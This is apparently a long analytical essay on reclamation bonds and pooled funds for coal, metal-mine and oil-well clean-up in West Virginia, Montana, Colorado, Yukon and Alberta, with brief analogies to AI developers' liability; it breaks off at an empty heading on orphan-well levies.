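West Virginia's reclamation tax on coal has been 27.9 cents a ton since 2012, with 12.9 cents going to a general reclamation fund and 15 cents to a water trust fund. In 2009 the state had combined taxes of 7 and 7.4 cents into one of 14.4 cents, according to the Federal Register, so the rate almost doubled in three years. But the tax raises money only while companies mine coal. The state had 304 working mines in 2001 and 162 in 2019, and its 2019 output was about 77.5 per cent of its 2012 level.

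### Scattered failures and a common slump

Suppose 100 operators each have one mine that would cost $10 million to reclaim, and each posts a $4 million bond. Each default costs the pool $6 million. Each operator digs a million tons a year and pays a tax of 12 cents a ton, so the pool collects $12 million a year. If each operator has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year, whatever happens to the others, two will default in an average year, and the tax exactly covers them. A reserve of $24 million, together with that year's tax, would cover six defaults in one year. Seven or more would happen about once in 250 years.

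Now suppose that no operators fail in an ordinary year, but about once in 20 years a fall in coal prices ruins 40 of them together. The average is still two failures a year, so an actuary who looked only at the average would recommend the same tax. If the slump comes after ten years, the pool has $144 million and owes $240 million. The 60 surviving operators dig only 40 million tons a year, so the tax now raises $4.8 million a year and would take 20 years to close the $96 million gap. Closing it in five years would require a tax of 48 cents a ton, four times the old rate, on companies that barely survived the slump.

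A pool can prepare for a slump by building a much larger reserve in good years. But legislators would then have to leave the growing reserve untouched for years while operators asked for a lower tax.

West Virginia's experience looks more like an industry-wide slump. The West Virginia Legislative Auditor counted six publicly traded coal companies, together holding 52 per cent of the state's permits, that declared bankruptcy between April 2014 and January 2016. None of the six had forfeited bonds by 2018, because the state's Department of Environmental Protection had negotiated arrangements to avoid forfeiture. Other companies bought many of the permits, and some of those buyers later failed too.

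### The failure of ERP Environmental Fund

ERP Environmental Fund was a coal company, despite its name. According to the Sierra Club (2020), an environmental group that campaigns against coal, ERP's founders created the company in 2015 solely to acquire permits from the bankrupt Patriot Coal. Quartz reported that states had once regarded such buyers as saviours because they promised to revive the mines and pay for the clean-up.

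By early 2020 ERP had no cash. According to Patterson, the department refused its request for money set aside for reclamation but let it use $1 million earmarked for treating water at former Patriot mines. Around 20 March ERP laid off its whole staff and left its mines unattended. The department sued six days later. Bailey Glasser's *WVDEP Files Lawsuit Against and Obtains Special Receiver over ERP Environmental Fund* (2020) lists the main allegations: 160 violations of state environmental law and failure to obey 118 orders to stop work or fix a problem.

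ERP held 111 permits, with bonds that the auditor put at about $123 million and the department at $115 million. Normally the department would have revoked the permits and seized the bonds, but it told the court that doing so could bankrupt ERP's main surety, Indemnity National Insurance Company, and overwhelm the Special Reclamation Fund "administratively and financially".

Whether the fund would have run out depends on what ERP's clean-up would have cost. Environmental groups took a figure of $230 million from the department's court filings, according to Jackson Kelly's *New Suit Claims WVDEP Failed to Inform OSM of Potential SRF Funding*. If Indemnity had paid its $115 million, the fund would have had to cover the other $115 million. The state's reclamation funds held about $190 million in spring 2021, so they could have covered that share and kept about $75 million for all the other mines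 in the state. If Indemnity had failed, the clean-up would have cost more than the funds held.

The West Virginia Legislative Auditor suggested that the cost could be much higher, up to $830 million for the permits ERP still held at the end of 2020. This figure assumes that bonds cover a tenth of the cost, as in past forfeitures. It is probably too high, because many of the bonds in those forfeitures must date from before 2001, when the rate was a flat $1,000 an acre. Water treatment could still push the cost well above $230 million, since it can last for decades and the fund's actuary found it hard to estimate.

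The department asked the court to appoint a special receiver, an outsider who would control ERP's property and operations. The receivership let the state avoid seizing all the bonds at once. The receiver could sell permits to other companies and spend ERP's remaining money on the most dangerous sites. By December 2020, sales and a few forfeitures had reduced ERP's holdings to 91 permits and $83 million in bonds.

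The receivership also shields what is left of ERP from most lawsuits. Only a regulator may sue ERP without permission from the receiver or the court, under terms set out in the Circuit Court of Kanawha County's *Order Regarding Motion of Special Receiver to Enforce Receivership Order* (2025). In September 2025, more than five years into the receivership, the court halted a county waste authority's nuisance claim against ERP on those grounds.

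Selling or working the mines has also been difficult. A federal judge stopped the receiver from surface mining at a former Patriot site in 2022 and from transferring a permit to a third party in 2023, according to Law360's *West Virginia Highlands Conservancy, Inc. et al v. ERP Environmental Fund, Inc*. An earlier settlement with environmental groups restricted mining there, and the judge ruled that the restrictions also applied to a buyer.

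A surety bond is supposed to give the state money when an operator fails, but West Virginia was afraid to collect most of it. Even so, the receivership may well have been better than a disorderly collapse.

### A few sureties behind many mines

In March 2021, Indemnity guaranteed about $620 million of West Virginia's coal reclamation bonds, or 66.9 per cent of the total. Five companies together guaranteed 90.7 per cent. Unlike several other states, West Virginia did not limit how much one surety could guarantee.

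Indemnity's capital was small compared with its coal bonds. Unless other insurers share the risk, the US Treasury limits a single federal bond to 10 per cent of a surety's capital and surplus, the money it has beyond its debts. Indemnity's limit was $7.25 million, which implies capital and surplus of about $73 million. Its West Virginia coal bonds alone totalled more than eight times its capital and surplus, and its ERP bonds would have been enough to wipe out the company. Reinsurance or collateral from its clients might have covered part of the loss, but the department evidently did not expect them to cover enough.

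An insurer can safely guarantee much more than its capital if its clients are unlikely to fail at the same time. Indemnity's clients were mostly coal companies in one state. Of the $571 million in bonds it had sold to its larger West Virginia clients, about $543 million covered companies with past bankruptcies or other financial trouble the auditor had noted. Bankruptcy may have made some of these companies sounder by reducing their debts, but they all still depended on the price of coal.

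A surety failure also harms operators that have done nothing wrong, because they must quickly find a new surety, perhaps when no insurer wants to bond coal mines. In the hypothetical slump above, the sureties owe $160 million at once. If a single surety has sold all the bonds and can pay only $60 million, the pool's gap grows from $96 million to $196 million.

Blackjewel's 2019 bankruptcy left permits that no reorganised company would take back. According to the Sierra Club, Blackjewel and Revelation Energy were liquidating in 2020 and about to abandon dozens of permits in Kentucky. Alpha, Arch and Peabody had replaced their self-bonds because their businesses survived. When a company liquidates and nobody buys its permits, the state can draw only on the bonds and whatever backs them. In Kentucky, that backing includes another pooled fund, the Kentucky Reclamation Guaranty Fund (2025).

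Lexington Coal, whose sister company Revelation had already failed, had bought many of Alpha's idle mines in West Virginia. Lexington was Indemnity's largest client in the state, with $160 million in bonds, more than ERP had.

Between March 2020 and March 2021, Indemnity's West Virginia coal bonds grew from about $450 million to $620 million. The department approved the increase even though it had told a court that one client's default could bankrupt the company. Shavell's account of judgment-proof parties helps explain why a surety might want to grow in that position. Indemnity earned a fee on every bond it sold but could lose only its $73 million, whether $125 million or $620 million of its bonds failed.

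In 2019 the West Virginia Legislative Auditor found that the department was also not enforcing a rule that sureties must have a certificate from the Treasury. Two years later the auditor recommended legal limits on the size of a single bond and on the total from one surety. Such limits would work best if the state introduced them gradually, when other insurers were willing to sell bonds. If the state imposed them during a slump, solvent operators might be unable to buy a bond.

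### The audit, the lawsuits and the fund in 2026

Weak enforcement had increased the fund's risks. Operators can ask the department to classify a mine as inactive for a limited time. To extend that time, most must post a bond for the full reclamation cost. The West Virginia Legislative Auditor found 61 inactive permits beyond the normal limit, and only five had full bonds. The other 56 could cost the fund $279 million, again assuming that bonds cover a tenth of the work. In 2020, the department had also moved 55 permits from "inactive" to "active, no coal removed", a status that no law or rule defined.

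Seventy companies also owed the pool a total of $5.3 million in unpaid reclamation tax. The department kept no record of how much coal each company mined, so it could not check whether the others were paying the right amount.

The legislature ordered a study of other ways to finance the fund as early as 2005, and the Marshall University Center for Business and Economic Research (2006) carried it out. Yet in February 2020 the department published a report on the fund that, according to the Sierra Club (2020), flatly contradicted what the department told the court about ERP a month later.

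The Sierra Club and two other groups sued in July 2020, arguing that federal law required the department to tell OSMRE that the fund was badly short of money. A federal judge let the case continue, the West Virginia Record reported, and in December the department wrote to OSMRE. A second lawsuit sought to make OSMRE respond. According to West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *Coal mine Special Reclamation*, OSMRE ruled in August 2021 that West Virginia's programme violated federal law. OSMRE also said the state had still not fully fixed problems the agency had identified in 2002.

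The remedy took four more years. OSMRE ordered the state to track its reclamation liabilities accurately, including water treatment, and approved the state's plan in July 2025. *States grapple with mine cleanup as Trump calls for coal comeback* (Northey, 2025) explains that West Virginia would start counting potential costs at all permitted mines on 27 August. This should make a shortfall harder to hide, but it adds no money to the fund. OSMRE's rule on the state's 2009 tax change did not appear until December 2025, 16 years later (Federal Register, 2025).

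The fund's total balance has grown since the audit, to about $224 million at the end of September 2025. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (2026) reported $207.9 million in the water trust fund, up from $151.6 million in March 2021. The general reclamation fund had only $16 million, down from $35.8 million in 2021, although the department can draw on the water fund when it needs cash. In 2019 the actuary projected $497 million in costs over 20 years from permits already issued. That projection is old, but the fund probably still relies heavily on future tax from a declining industry.

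*A Cautionary Tale Out of West Virginia*, a law review note, blames state capture (the industry's excessive influence over its regulator) and argues for federal financial assurance rules for metal mines. That influence may explain the low bonds and lenient enforcement. But West Virginia's pool already had federal approval and supervision, and OSMRE had known about its weaknesses for almost two decades before it acted.

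### What a pool can do that a bond cannot

A pool lets smaller companies enter the industry. Suppose an operator wants to open a 100-acre surface mine, and its surety demands collateral for the whole bond. At the averages above, the operator would have to post about $288,000 under West Virginia's system, compared with $636,000 for a full-cost bond. If the mine produces 200,000 tons a year, the operator would also owe about $56,000 a year in tax, but only once it starts mining coal.

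A pool can also pay for unexpected water treatment that costs more than the amount of a surety bond. It can keep paying as long as it has money, and the tax that funds it can rise if the industry can afford it.

Members of a pool also have a reason to watch one another, since they share the cost of a default, and they may spot a badly run mine sooner than an inspector would. This incentive weakens as the pool grows. In the hypothetical pool of 100 operators, one failure costs each of the others about $60,000, so no member would spend $100,000 to examine another. In a pool of ten, the same failure would cost each of the others about $667,000, so the examination would be worth the money if it was likely to prevent the default. But a small pool has fewer members to absorb a large loss. Joint liability among AI developers would involve the same trade-off.

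Members can act on what they learn only if they have some power over each other, such as a right to inspect mines, charge risky operators more or refuse them entry. West Virginia's tax gives them no such power. Every operator pays the same rate per ton, and the department decides who gets a permit. An eight-member advisory council monitors the fund, but it can only make recommendations, and its seat for the general public was vacant for at least four years.

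## Hardrock mines that need water treatment forever

Unlike West Virginia's pooled fund, a reclamation bond cannot grow if cleanup costs more than estimated, so somebody else must pay the difference. This matters most at some hardrock mines, which produce metals such as gold and copper, because they pollute water for so long that nobody can predict when treatment will end.

### How a clean-up loses its end date

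Many metal ores contain sulfides, compounds of sulfur and metal that change little while buried below the water table. Mining breaks up the rock and drains it, so air and water reach the sulfides and react with them to form sulfuric acid. The acid dissolves metals from the surrounding rock and carries them into streams. This acid drainage can continue for as long as sulfides remain exposed, possibly for centuries.

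A company can finish refilling a pit, but a water treatment plant needs staff, chemicals and repairs every year, and the pollution returns if treatment stops.

Gold mines often also have to treat the liquid from cyanide heap leaching. In this process, a company piles ore on a lined pad and sprinkles it with a cyanide solution, which dissolves the gold and drains out at the bottom. Rain and melting snow add to the liquid in the heap, so somebody has to keep pumping and treating it even if the company has gone bankrupt.

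### Summitville

Galactic Resources, a Canadian company, ran the Summitville gold mine in southern Colorado from the mid-1980s. The mine's ore heap covered 46 acres and contained more than nine million tons (Alms and McNamara 1994). Cyanide leaked from the mine into streams that feed the Alamosa River, where the pollution killed fish and endangered farms that irrigated with its water.

Mining had already stopped when the operator declared bankruptcy in December 1992. According to The Northern Miner's *The Summitville story*, the mine cost $200 million to build and brought in only $120 million from gold. The mine never made a profit, so instalments paid out of profits would have raised no money.

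The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over at Colorado's request and first had to stop the heap from releasing cyanide solution. Galactic had posted a bond, but High Country News' *Summitville an expensive lesson* reports that it "didn't amount to much". People and companies with no connection to the mine paid almost the whole cost through Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous sites.

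EPA estimated that cost at $152 million. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Summitville Mine, Colorado* gives a figure above $200 million, including continued water treatment. The estimates probably differ because nobody knew how long treatment would last. Galactic's bond was too small to have allowed for much treatment.

### Zortman-Landusky

Pegasus Gold had much larger bonds when it went bankrupt in 1998. It had operated Zortman and Landusky, two neighbouring gold mines in Montana, since 1979. *Zortman-Landusky Reclamation* lists a $30 million reclamation bond and about $10 million in water-treatment bonds. Surety companies had guaranteed the work, whereas the Wyoming coal companies had guaranteed their own. Montana got its money after a settlement with the sureties.

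The money was still not enough. Montana DEQ's *Record of Decision*, in which the state's environmental regulator chose a reclamation plan, found that the earthwork needed another $5 million at Zortman and $17.5 million at Landusky. A trust fund for long-term water treatment needed about $11 million more. The shortfall totaled about $33.5 million, not much less than the original bonds.

The bonds also didn't cover pollution that nobody had yet noticed. Montana's natural resources department (DNRC) traces the damage in a stream called Swift Gulch to the neighbouring open pit, which lowered the water table and exposed sulfides in faults beneath the stream. The resulting acid drainage became evident only after Pegasus had failed, when it was too late to ask the company for a larger bond.

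*Cleanup costs at Zortman-Landsky gold mines continue to mount* (Puckett, 2018) reports that the clean-up had cost $77 million by 2018, almost $50 million of it public money. The public share would be nearer $37 million if the bonds supplied the full $40 million. Mountain Journal puts the total at $80 million to $85 million by 2022 and reports that regulators see no end to treatment. Montana spends up to $2 million a year containing the pollution, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Companies polluted Western waters. Taxpayers are picking up the tab*.

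Montana's regulator had to take on four Pegasus mine sites at once. In *Lessons Learned in Montana*, McCullough (2021), one of the regulator's officials, points out that water treatment costs continue during a bankruptcy and concludes that laws and bonds must give regulators immediate access to the money. Even a large enough bond is of limited use if the state has to argue with a surety for a year while contaminated water rises behind a dam.

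Earthworks (2021), a group that campaigns against mining pollution, reviewed government documents on 12 Montana mines and found that predictions of water quality had been wrong at 11 of them and that bonds were too small at five. The sample is small and comes from one state, but it suggests that Swift Gulch was not an isolated case.

A wrong prediction about water quality can cause a much larger error in a bond estimate than a wrong diesel price, because a bond that assumes clean water may include no money for treatment, as at coal mines.

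Suppose a mine has a 30 per cent chance of needing water treatment that would cost $100 million. A bond based on the most likely outcome would include nothing for treatment, while one based on the average would include $30 million, which is too much if the water stays clean and $70 million too little if it doesn't. Only a bond for the full $100 million protects the public in every case, but most operators would then be paying to guarantee work that is never needed. Insurance or a pooled fund suits this kind of risk better, as long as the mines do not all start producing acidic water at the same time.

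### The arithmetic of a perpetual obligation

A fund that has to pay for treatment forever can spend only its returns. If it starts with *F* and earns a yearly return *r* after inflation, it can spend *rF* each year without shrinking. Setting that equal to the annual cost *A* gives

fund = annual cost / real return.

Treatment that costs 10 million dollars a year forever needs a fund of 500 million dollars at a real return of 2 per cent, but only 250 million at 4 per cent. The assumed return matters much less for treatment that eventually ends. Thirty years of the same treatment would need about 224 million at 2 per cent and 173 million at 4 per cent, so the lower return raises the required fund by about 30 per cent instead of doubling it.

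A company therefore has good reason to argue for the higher return. If the regulator accepts 4 per cent and the fund earns 2, the 250 million runs out after 35 years, by which time the company may have been gone for decades.

Costs that rise faster than inflation have a similar effect. If they rise at a rate *g* each year after inflation, the fund must equal *A* / (*r* − *g*). At a return of 2 per cent and cost growth of 1 per cent, treatment that costs $10 million in the first year needs a fund of $1 billion.

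The bill hardly changes if treatment lasts a century instead of forever, because at 2 per cent the first century requires 431 million of the 500 million. An operator might object that nobody can know whether treatment will last forever, but that uncertainty would not justify setting aside much less.

If water treatment at Zortman-Landusky costs Montana 2 million dollars a year indefinitely, the same formula implies that the state needs roughly 100 million dollars at 2 per cent or 50 million at 4 per cent. Pegasus had posted about 10 million in water-treatment bonds.

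### Re-estimating the bond, and why operators resist

Regulators can correct some errors by repeating the cost estimate while the mine is still earning money. GAO's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2016) found that American regulators had to review the amount of financial assurance periodically for both metal and coal mines. Mining companies usually need a separate estimate for each site, whereas reactor owners start from a standard federal formula.

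For example, the government of Yukon, Canada, is supposed to reassess the security for the Eagle gold mine every two years, according to Page (2024), in *YG looks to raise Eagle Mine security requirement*. The company submits an updated closure plan with its own cost estimate. The government then checks what it would have to pay to do the work itself when the liability peaks in the next two years.

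Eagle's owner, Victoria Gold, proposed C$85 million in October 2022. According to the Government of Yukon's *Reasons for Decision* (2024), the government then hired an engineering firm to check the figures, questioned the company twice and consulted the First Nation of Na-Cho Nyäk Dun, on whose territory the mine lies. In November 2023 it issued a draft estimate of C$113 million. Victoria Gold replied with C$91.2 million, and in January 2024 the government, which held C$68.7 million at the time, settled on C$103.7 million.

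Much of the dispute was about ordinary assumptions. Victoria Gold had carried forward old prices for many items, and it allowed 10 per cent for engineering and project management, while the government settled on 15. It also planned to destroy the cyanide with a chemical method that reviewers considered unproven at the site. Until the company could show that the method worked, the government included the cost of building and running a treatment plant. This rule is sensible because an operator could otherwise reduce its bond just by proposing a cheaper technology.

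Operators resist increases because they pay for them immediately. In June 2022 the Yukon Water Board, a separate regulator, ordered Victoria Gold to provide about C$105 million in security. Ten days later the government set the amount at C$68.7 million, and the company asked a court to suspend the requirement to provide the difference. Radio Canada International's *Yukon judge grants stay to mining company over higher security payment* (2022) reports that the company succeeded partly because the extra security would have cost it C$400,000 to C$500,000 a year, which it could not have recovered if it later won its appeal. The judge also noted that neither the board nor the government had identified a risk of closure or serious damage that required immediate reclamation.

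The extra cover was still cheap. At C$500,000 a year for about C$36 million, it was worth having if the chance of needing the money in any year was above 1.4 per cent. But the company would pay the fee and the public would get most of the benefit. A government that waits for a specific danger before asking for more security also risks asking too late, as Wyoming did with Alpha. At Yukon's Minto mine, the government had asked for C$93 million but held only C$75.2 million when the owner abandoned the site in May 2023.

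### The collapse at Eagle

On 24 June 2024, part of Eagle's heap gave way and released about two million tonnes of ore and water containing cyanide. Global News' *Singapore firm set to buy Yukon's Eagle Gold mine for $140M* (2026) reports that an independent review blamed a section that was too steep and drained poorly. In August 2024, a court put Victoria Gold into receivership under the accounting firm PwC.

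Yukon was better prepared than Colorado or Montana had been. It drew about C$105 million from Victoria Gold's surety bonds, so the company had evidently provided the increase set in January. The earlier court case therefore did not reduce the final amount, but it would have if the heap had failed in 2023.

Even so, the bonds ran out. By October 2026 the government had advanced C$185 million to the receiver, including about C$80 million of its own money, according to PwC's *Sale Process* (2026). The receiver also raised money by selling royalties for C$55 million and recovering gold from water in the heap, according to the Government of Yukon's *Victoria Gold Corporation's Eagle Mine heap leach failure* (2026).

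Re-estimates had accounted for changes in prices and in the size of the mine, but not for an accident. The January 2024 estimate was for closing an intact mine and included C$15.7 million for interim care and maintenance. After the collapse, Yukon's mines minister said that if the mine was not sold, care and maintenance would cost about C$72 million a year and closure an estimated C$200 million more. Care and maintenance alone would have used up the whole C$105 million in less than 18 months.

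In December 2026 an Ontario court approved the sale of Victoria Gold to Boroo, a Singapore-based mining company, for C$140 million, according to Global News' *Ontario court approves $140M sale of Eagle Gold Mine*. Boroo pays C$40 million by closing, which is due at the end of the month. It owes another C$50 million when it gets permits to restart the mine and the last C$50 million when commercial production begins. The receiver expects permitting to take about four years.

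If all of this happens, the government will recover the money it advanced directly, with interest. If the permits don't come in time despite reasonable efforts, Boroo can reclaim up to C$55 million, which is more than it will have paid. Yukon's recovery therefore depends on the mine reopening, much as Wyoming's depended on its coal mines staying in business. The First Nation of Na-Cho Nyäk Dun said in spring 2026 that it had not consented to a sale or a restart, according to CHON FM's *FNNND calls out Yukon government over exclusive mine sale talks demands consent*.

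Boroo will also provide about C$104 million in interim security. This is nearly the same amount that proved too small in 2024, and about half the minister's estimate of closure costs. The government can reassess the security when it issues new permits.

### The dispute over federal security for American mines

The Bureau of Land Management's 2001 ban on new self-bonds for metal mines on federal land did nothing to correct low estimates of reclamation costs. Pegasus's bonds came from sureties, so they would have fallen just as short under the new rule.

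The 1980 Superfund law already included a broader federal requirement. Section 108(b) directed the government to require financial assurance from classes of facilities that handle hazardous substances, and to choose the first classes by 1983. EPA chose hardrock mining in 2009, after a lawsuit. In January 2017 it proposed a rule, citing "abundant evidence" that these mines still posed risks.

Thirteen months later, under a new administration, the agency published its decision not to issue the rule. EPA's *Financial Responsibility Requirements Under CERCLA Section 108(b) for Classes of Facilities* (2018) argues that modern mining practices, together with existing state and federal programmes, had made taxpayer-funded clean-ups much less likely. The rule would have cost the industry $111 million to $171 million a year, while EPA expected to spend only $15 million to $15.5 million a year on such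 clean-ups. It might also have displaced state bonding rules. Insurers said they would be less willing to sell the cover because the law would let claimants sue them directly.

Mining companies, the Bureau of Land Management and the Forest Service agreed that the extra security was unnecessary, but environmental groups sued. Their lawyer told Bloomberg Law that EPA had ignored "significant" contamination risks (*EPA Wasn't Required to Issue Hardrock Mining Rule*, 2019). In court, the groups argued that "risk" in the law included not only public spending but also harm to health and the environment, and that Congress had ordered EPA to regulate.

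The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments in *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler* (2019). It found the word "risk" ambiguous and EPA's financial reading reasonable, and it held that the law left EPA to decide which classes of facilities to regulate. EPA was therefore allowed to decline to regulate, but the court did not decide whether declining was wise. The judges relied on the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024 but left earlier rulings based on it in place.

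EPA's cost comparison is a serious argument against the 2017 proposal, but it omits some public costs. It counts clean-ups that EPA pays for, whereas Montana and the Bureau of Land Management paid much of the cost at Zortman-Landusky. Costs also arrive unevenly, which an annual average doesn't show. One clean-up as expensive as Summitville's every ten years would average about $15 million a year.

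EPA was right that old mines are weak evidence about new ones, since Summitville and Zortman-Landusky both led regulators to change their practices. Eagle is harder to reconcile with the agency's reasoning, because its owner had a modern permit and a recently updated bond, and the public still had to advance C$80 million. Eagle is in Canada, however, so it is only indirect evidence about American rules. EPA can still demand financial assurance at an individual American mine as part of a clean-up, but by then the pollution has usually begun and the owner may no longer be able to buy a bond.

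## Oil wells in Alberta and Texas: creditor priority and compulsory bonds

When a company fails and the regulator holds too little security, the public competes with the company's lenders for whatever is left. In 2019 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that a bankrupt oil company's assets had to go towards clean-up before repaying its bank.

Oil wells also provide unusually good evidence on whether bonds change a company's behaviour before it defaults. Texas has thousands of small operators and began requiring a bond from each of them in 2002.

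When a well stops producing, its owner must plug it and then reclaim the land around it. An unplugged well can leak methane and pollute groundwater. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of plugging an American well at $20,000 to $180,000. A single well is much cheaper to clean up than a mine, but a small company may own dozens that no longer earn anything.

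### Redwater's good wells and bad wells

Redwater Energy was a small Alberta company with 84 wells, seven facilities and 36 pipelines. By 2015, when the accounting firm Grant Thornton became its receiver, 72 of these 127 assets were inactive or spent, according to the summary of its Supreme Court case in *Canada Supreme Court Reports* (2019). Redwater owed about C$5.1 million to ATB Financial, a bank owned by the Alberta government. ATB knew about the clean-up obligations when it made the loan in 2013.

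The Alberta Energy Regulator told Grant Thornton to deal with all the wells before paying any creditor. Grant Thornton calculated that closing the spent wells would probably cost more than the good ones would sell for. It therefore took control of the 17 most productive wells, three facilities and 12 pipelines, which it planned to sell for the creditors' benefit, and renounced the other 95 assets. The regulator responded by ordering the closure of the renounced assets.

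Grant Thornton relied on a section of Canada's federal bankruptcy law about trustees who give up contaminated property. An Alberta judge accepted its argument in May 2016, and a majority of the province's Court of Appeal later agreed. Both courts treated the regulator as an unsecured creditor trying to be paid before a secured one.

Other receivers and trustees could now do the same. They disclaimed about 1,000 sites over the next 13 months, with estimated liabilities of more than C$56 million, according to a statement by the regulator that Indigenous Watchdog reposted.

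### Why the Supreme Court put clean-up first

The Supreme Court of Canada reversed the lower courts by five votes to two. By then, Grant Thornton had sold or given up all of Redwater's assets and a court was holding the proceeds, according to the Supreme Court's plain-language summary, *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019). The majority ordered that this money be used to close and reclaim the sites before any creditor received anything.

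The majority first held that the bankruptcy law protects trustees from having to pay for a clean-up with their own money, but does not release the bankrupt company's estate (its remaining money and property) from that obligation.

The judges then had to decide whether the regulator's orders were claims to be ranked alongside the company's other debts. They applied a test from an earlier case, under which an obligation is such a claim if the company owes it to a creditor, it arose before the bankruptcy, and a court can put a monetary value on it. The majority found that a regulator enforcing a duty to the public is not a creditor, because it does not stand to gain financially. They also thought it too uncertain that the regulator would do the work itself and seek repayment. In Alberta that work falls to the Orphan Well Association, a non-profit body that can recover its costs only from any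 deposit the regulator holds.

Justices Côté and Moldaver dissented. In their view, the law lets a trustee give up worthless property to recover as much as possible for creditors. They also gave the earlier test a simpler reading, under which a regulator that enforces an order against a debtor is a creditor. Otherwise, they argued, governments could escape the federal order of payment by presenting their claims as public duties.

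The dissenters had a point, since a lender loses the same amount whether a court calls the clean-up a duty or a debt. But ATB could have charged more interest or lent less, while people living near the wells had no chance to negotiate. That seems a good reason to make lenders bear the loss, though it is an argument about policy rather than the wording of the bankruptcy law.

The majority's reasoning in Redwater depends on a duty that a public authority can enforce. An AI developer's voluntary promise of safety effort creates no such duty, so the ruling would not put that promise ahead of the claims of the developer's lenders unless a law made it binding.

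### How much priority is worth

Suppose a bankrupt company's good wells would sell for C$6 million, closing its bad wells would cost C$8 million, and it owes a bank C$5 million. If the receiver can disclaim the bad wells, the bank gets its C$5 million back, other creditors share the remaining C$1 million, and somebody else has to pay the C$8 million for clean-up. Under Redwater, the whole C$6 million goes to clean-up, so the creditors get nothing and the clean-up is still C$2 million short.

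The ruling could also prevent some of these shortfalls, because a bank that expects to be paid last will look at a borrower's old wells before it lends. Torys' *SCC says orphan wells cannot be ignored* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, advised lenders to consider how much to hold back from a loan for clean-up, but it did not measure whether lending changed. Tighter lending may also hurt sound companies, and a bank that expects to recover nothing has little reason to pay a receiver to find buyers for the good wells.

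Later insolvencies followed the new order of payment. BDO's *Bench Brief of Receiver*, filed in the insolvency of the oil company Bow River, told the court that sale proceeds must go to environmental obligations before any creditor. According to a legal commentary indexed by vLex, Alberta's Court of Appeal further clarified the ruling's scope in the 2022 Manitok case. The court directed money from the sale of good wells to the cleanup of the company's other sites, ahead of contractors who held liens.

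Priority did not protect Alberta from its largest failure. Long Run Exploration went into receivership in March 2025, six years after the ruling. Alberta Energy Regulator's *AER Designates Long Run Exploration Ltd.'s Sites to Orphan Well Association* (2026) announced that the Orphan Well Association would take over the company's remaining 4,031 wells and 383 facilities.

### Kovacs and Midlantic

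The US Supreme Court had given cleanup duties less protection in *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985). The head of a waste company had agreed to a court order to clean up a polluted site but had not obeyed it. Ohio had a receiver take over the site and the executive's assets, and the executive then filed for personal bankruptcy. The Court held that, since he no longer controlled the site, Ohio could seek only money from him. His duty to clean up had therefore become a debt that bankruptcy could cancel.

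A year later, *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* concerned a bankrupt company that had left oil contaminated with toxic chemicals at sites in New York and New Jersey. Its trustee tried to abandon the sites because cleaning them up would cost more than they were worth. The Court held, five to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law that is reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. The majority did not decide how clean-up costs rank against other claims.

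Midlantic therefore restricts abandonment much as Redwater does, but it has no equivalent rule about who gets paid first. American courts have often treated clean-up costs as an expense of the bankruptcy, which puts them ahead of unsecured creditors' claims. A lender with a claim on particular wells can usually still collect from their sale, so ATB would probably have recovered more in the United States.

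In one Texas case, an owner sold its valuable wells and tried to abandon the rest. The court found that the trustee had "an inescapable obligation to plug the unproductive wells", according to *Faltering Oil and Gas Firms Are Leaving a Multi-billion Dollar Cleanup Bill*, an article from the climate news site DeSmog. DeSmog adds that walking away is still the most likely outcome of a bankruptcy.

Kovacs and Redwater also give regulators an incentive not to do the cleanup themselves. In both countries, a regulator that does the work risks turning the company's enforceable duty into an ordinary debt. It may keep a stronger legal position by ordering the company to act and waiting, while the wells continue to leak.

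### Counting assets instead of collecting deposits

Redwater had never paid a deposit to Alberta's regulator. Each month the regulator divided the value it assigned to a company's licensed assets by the estimated cost of closing and reclaiming them. If this ratio fell below a prescribed level, the company had to pay a deposit, do some of the clean-up or transfer licences to another operator. Redwater's ratio did not fall below that level until after it had gone into receivership, so the rules had not required a deposit before then.

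Suppose a company's wells are worth C$150 million and would cost C$100 million to clean up. Its ratio of assets to clean-up costs is 1.5, so with a threshold of 1.0 it posts no security. As the wells run down, their value drops to C$60 million and the ratio to 0.6. The company must now post C$40 million, after losing 60 per cent of its asset value. If it does, the regulator holds C$40 million against a C$100 million clean-up and relies on the value of the wells for the other C$60 million.

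The ratio also leaves out bank debt. If the company had borrowed C$60 million against its wells, the bank and the regulator would both be counting on the same assets. Redwater made the test somewhat more realistic, because clean-up must now be paid for out of those assets before the bank is repaid. The American net-worth test for coal self-bonds was stricter on paper.

Yewchuk, a lawyer who has studied Alberta's clean-up rules, calls the system that ran from 2002 to 2020 catastrophically designed. Companies accumulated 89,000 inactive sites under it, while the regulator held little security. The newer rules still do not generally require a deposit for each well, according to *Unpaid Bills* (2026) by the Pembina Institute, an environmental think tank. The institute puts the province's oil and gas clean-up liabilities at C$60 billion. It also cites internal documents in which the regulator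 estimated them at as much as C$88 billion, nearly three times the official figure.

Alberta now also makes companies spend money on clean-up while they are still operating. The Alberta Energy Regulator sets a total for the whole industry and reviews it each year (*Industry-Wide Closure Spend Requirements for 2026*, 2025). Creditors cannot claim money that a solvent company has already spent on plugging wells, and no one has to predict whether the company will survive.

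Oil-sands mines, where companies dig up bitumen and store the waste in large ponds, have a separate programme with a similar asset test. Under rules that began in 2011, a mine posts a base deposit and owes much more only if its assets fall below three times its liabilities or it has less than 15 years of reserves left. The reserves trigger applies even when oil prices are high, so it should eventually bring in money from any mine that operates until its reserves run low. A mine that closes early because demand for oil has fallen may have paid very little.

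In late 2024 the official estimate of the mines' liabilities was C$57.3 billion, more than double the estimate six years earlier. Security covered only about C$1.7 billion, or 3 per cent, according to DeSmog's *Alberta’s Oil Sands Operators Still Won’t Pay for Their Own Cleanup*. In 2021 the province had promised a review, and its environment department told BOE Report (2021) that the aim was to collect appropriate funds over the life of each project. Yewchuk and Olszynski (2025) report in *The 2025 Mine Financial Security Program Update* that the review ended in February 2025 with minor changes. By then, though, the regulator had begun to collect security for an ageing mine run by Syncrude, one of the oldest operators.

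### The levy for orphan wells

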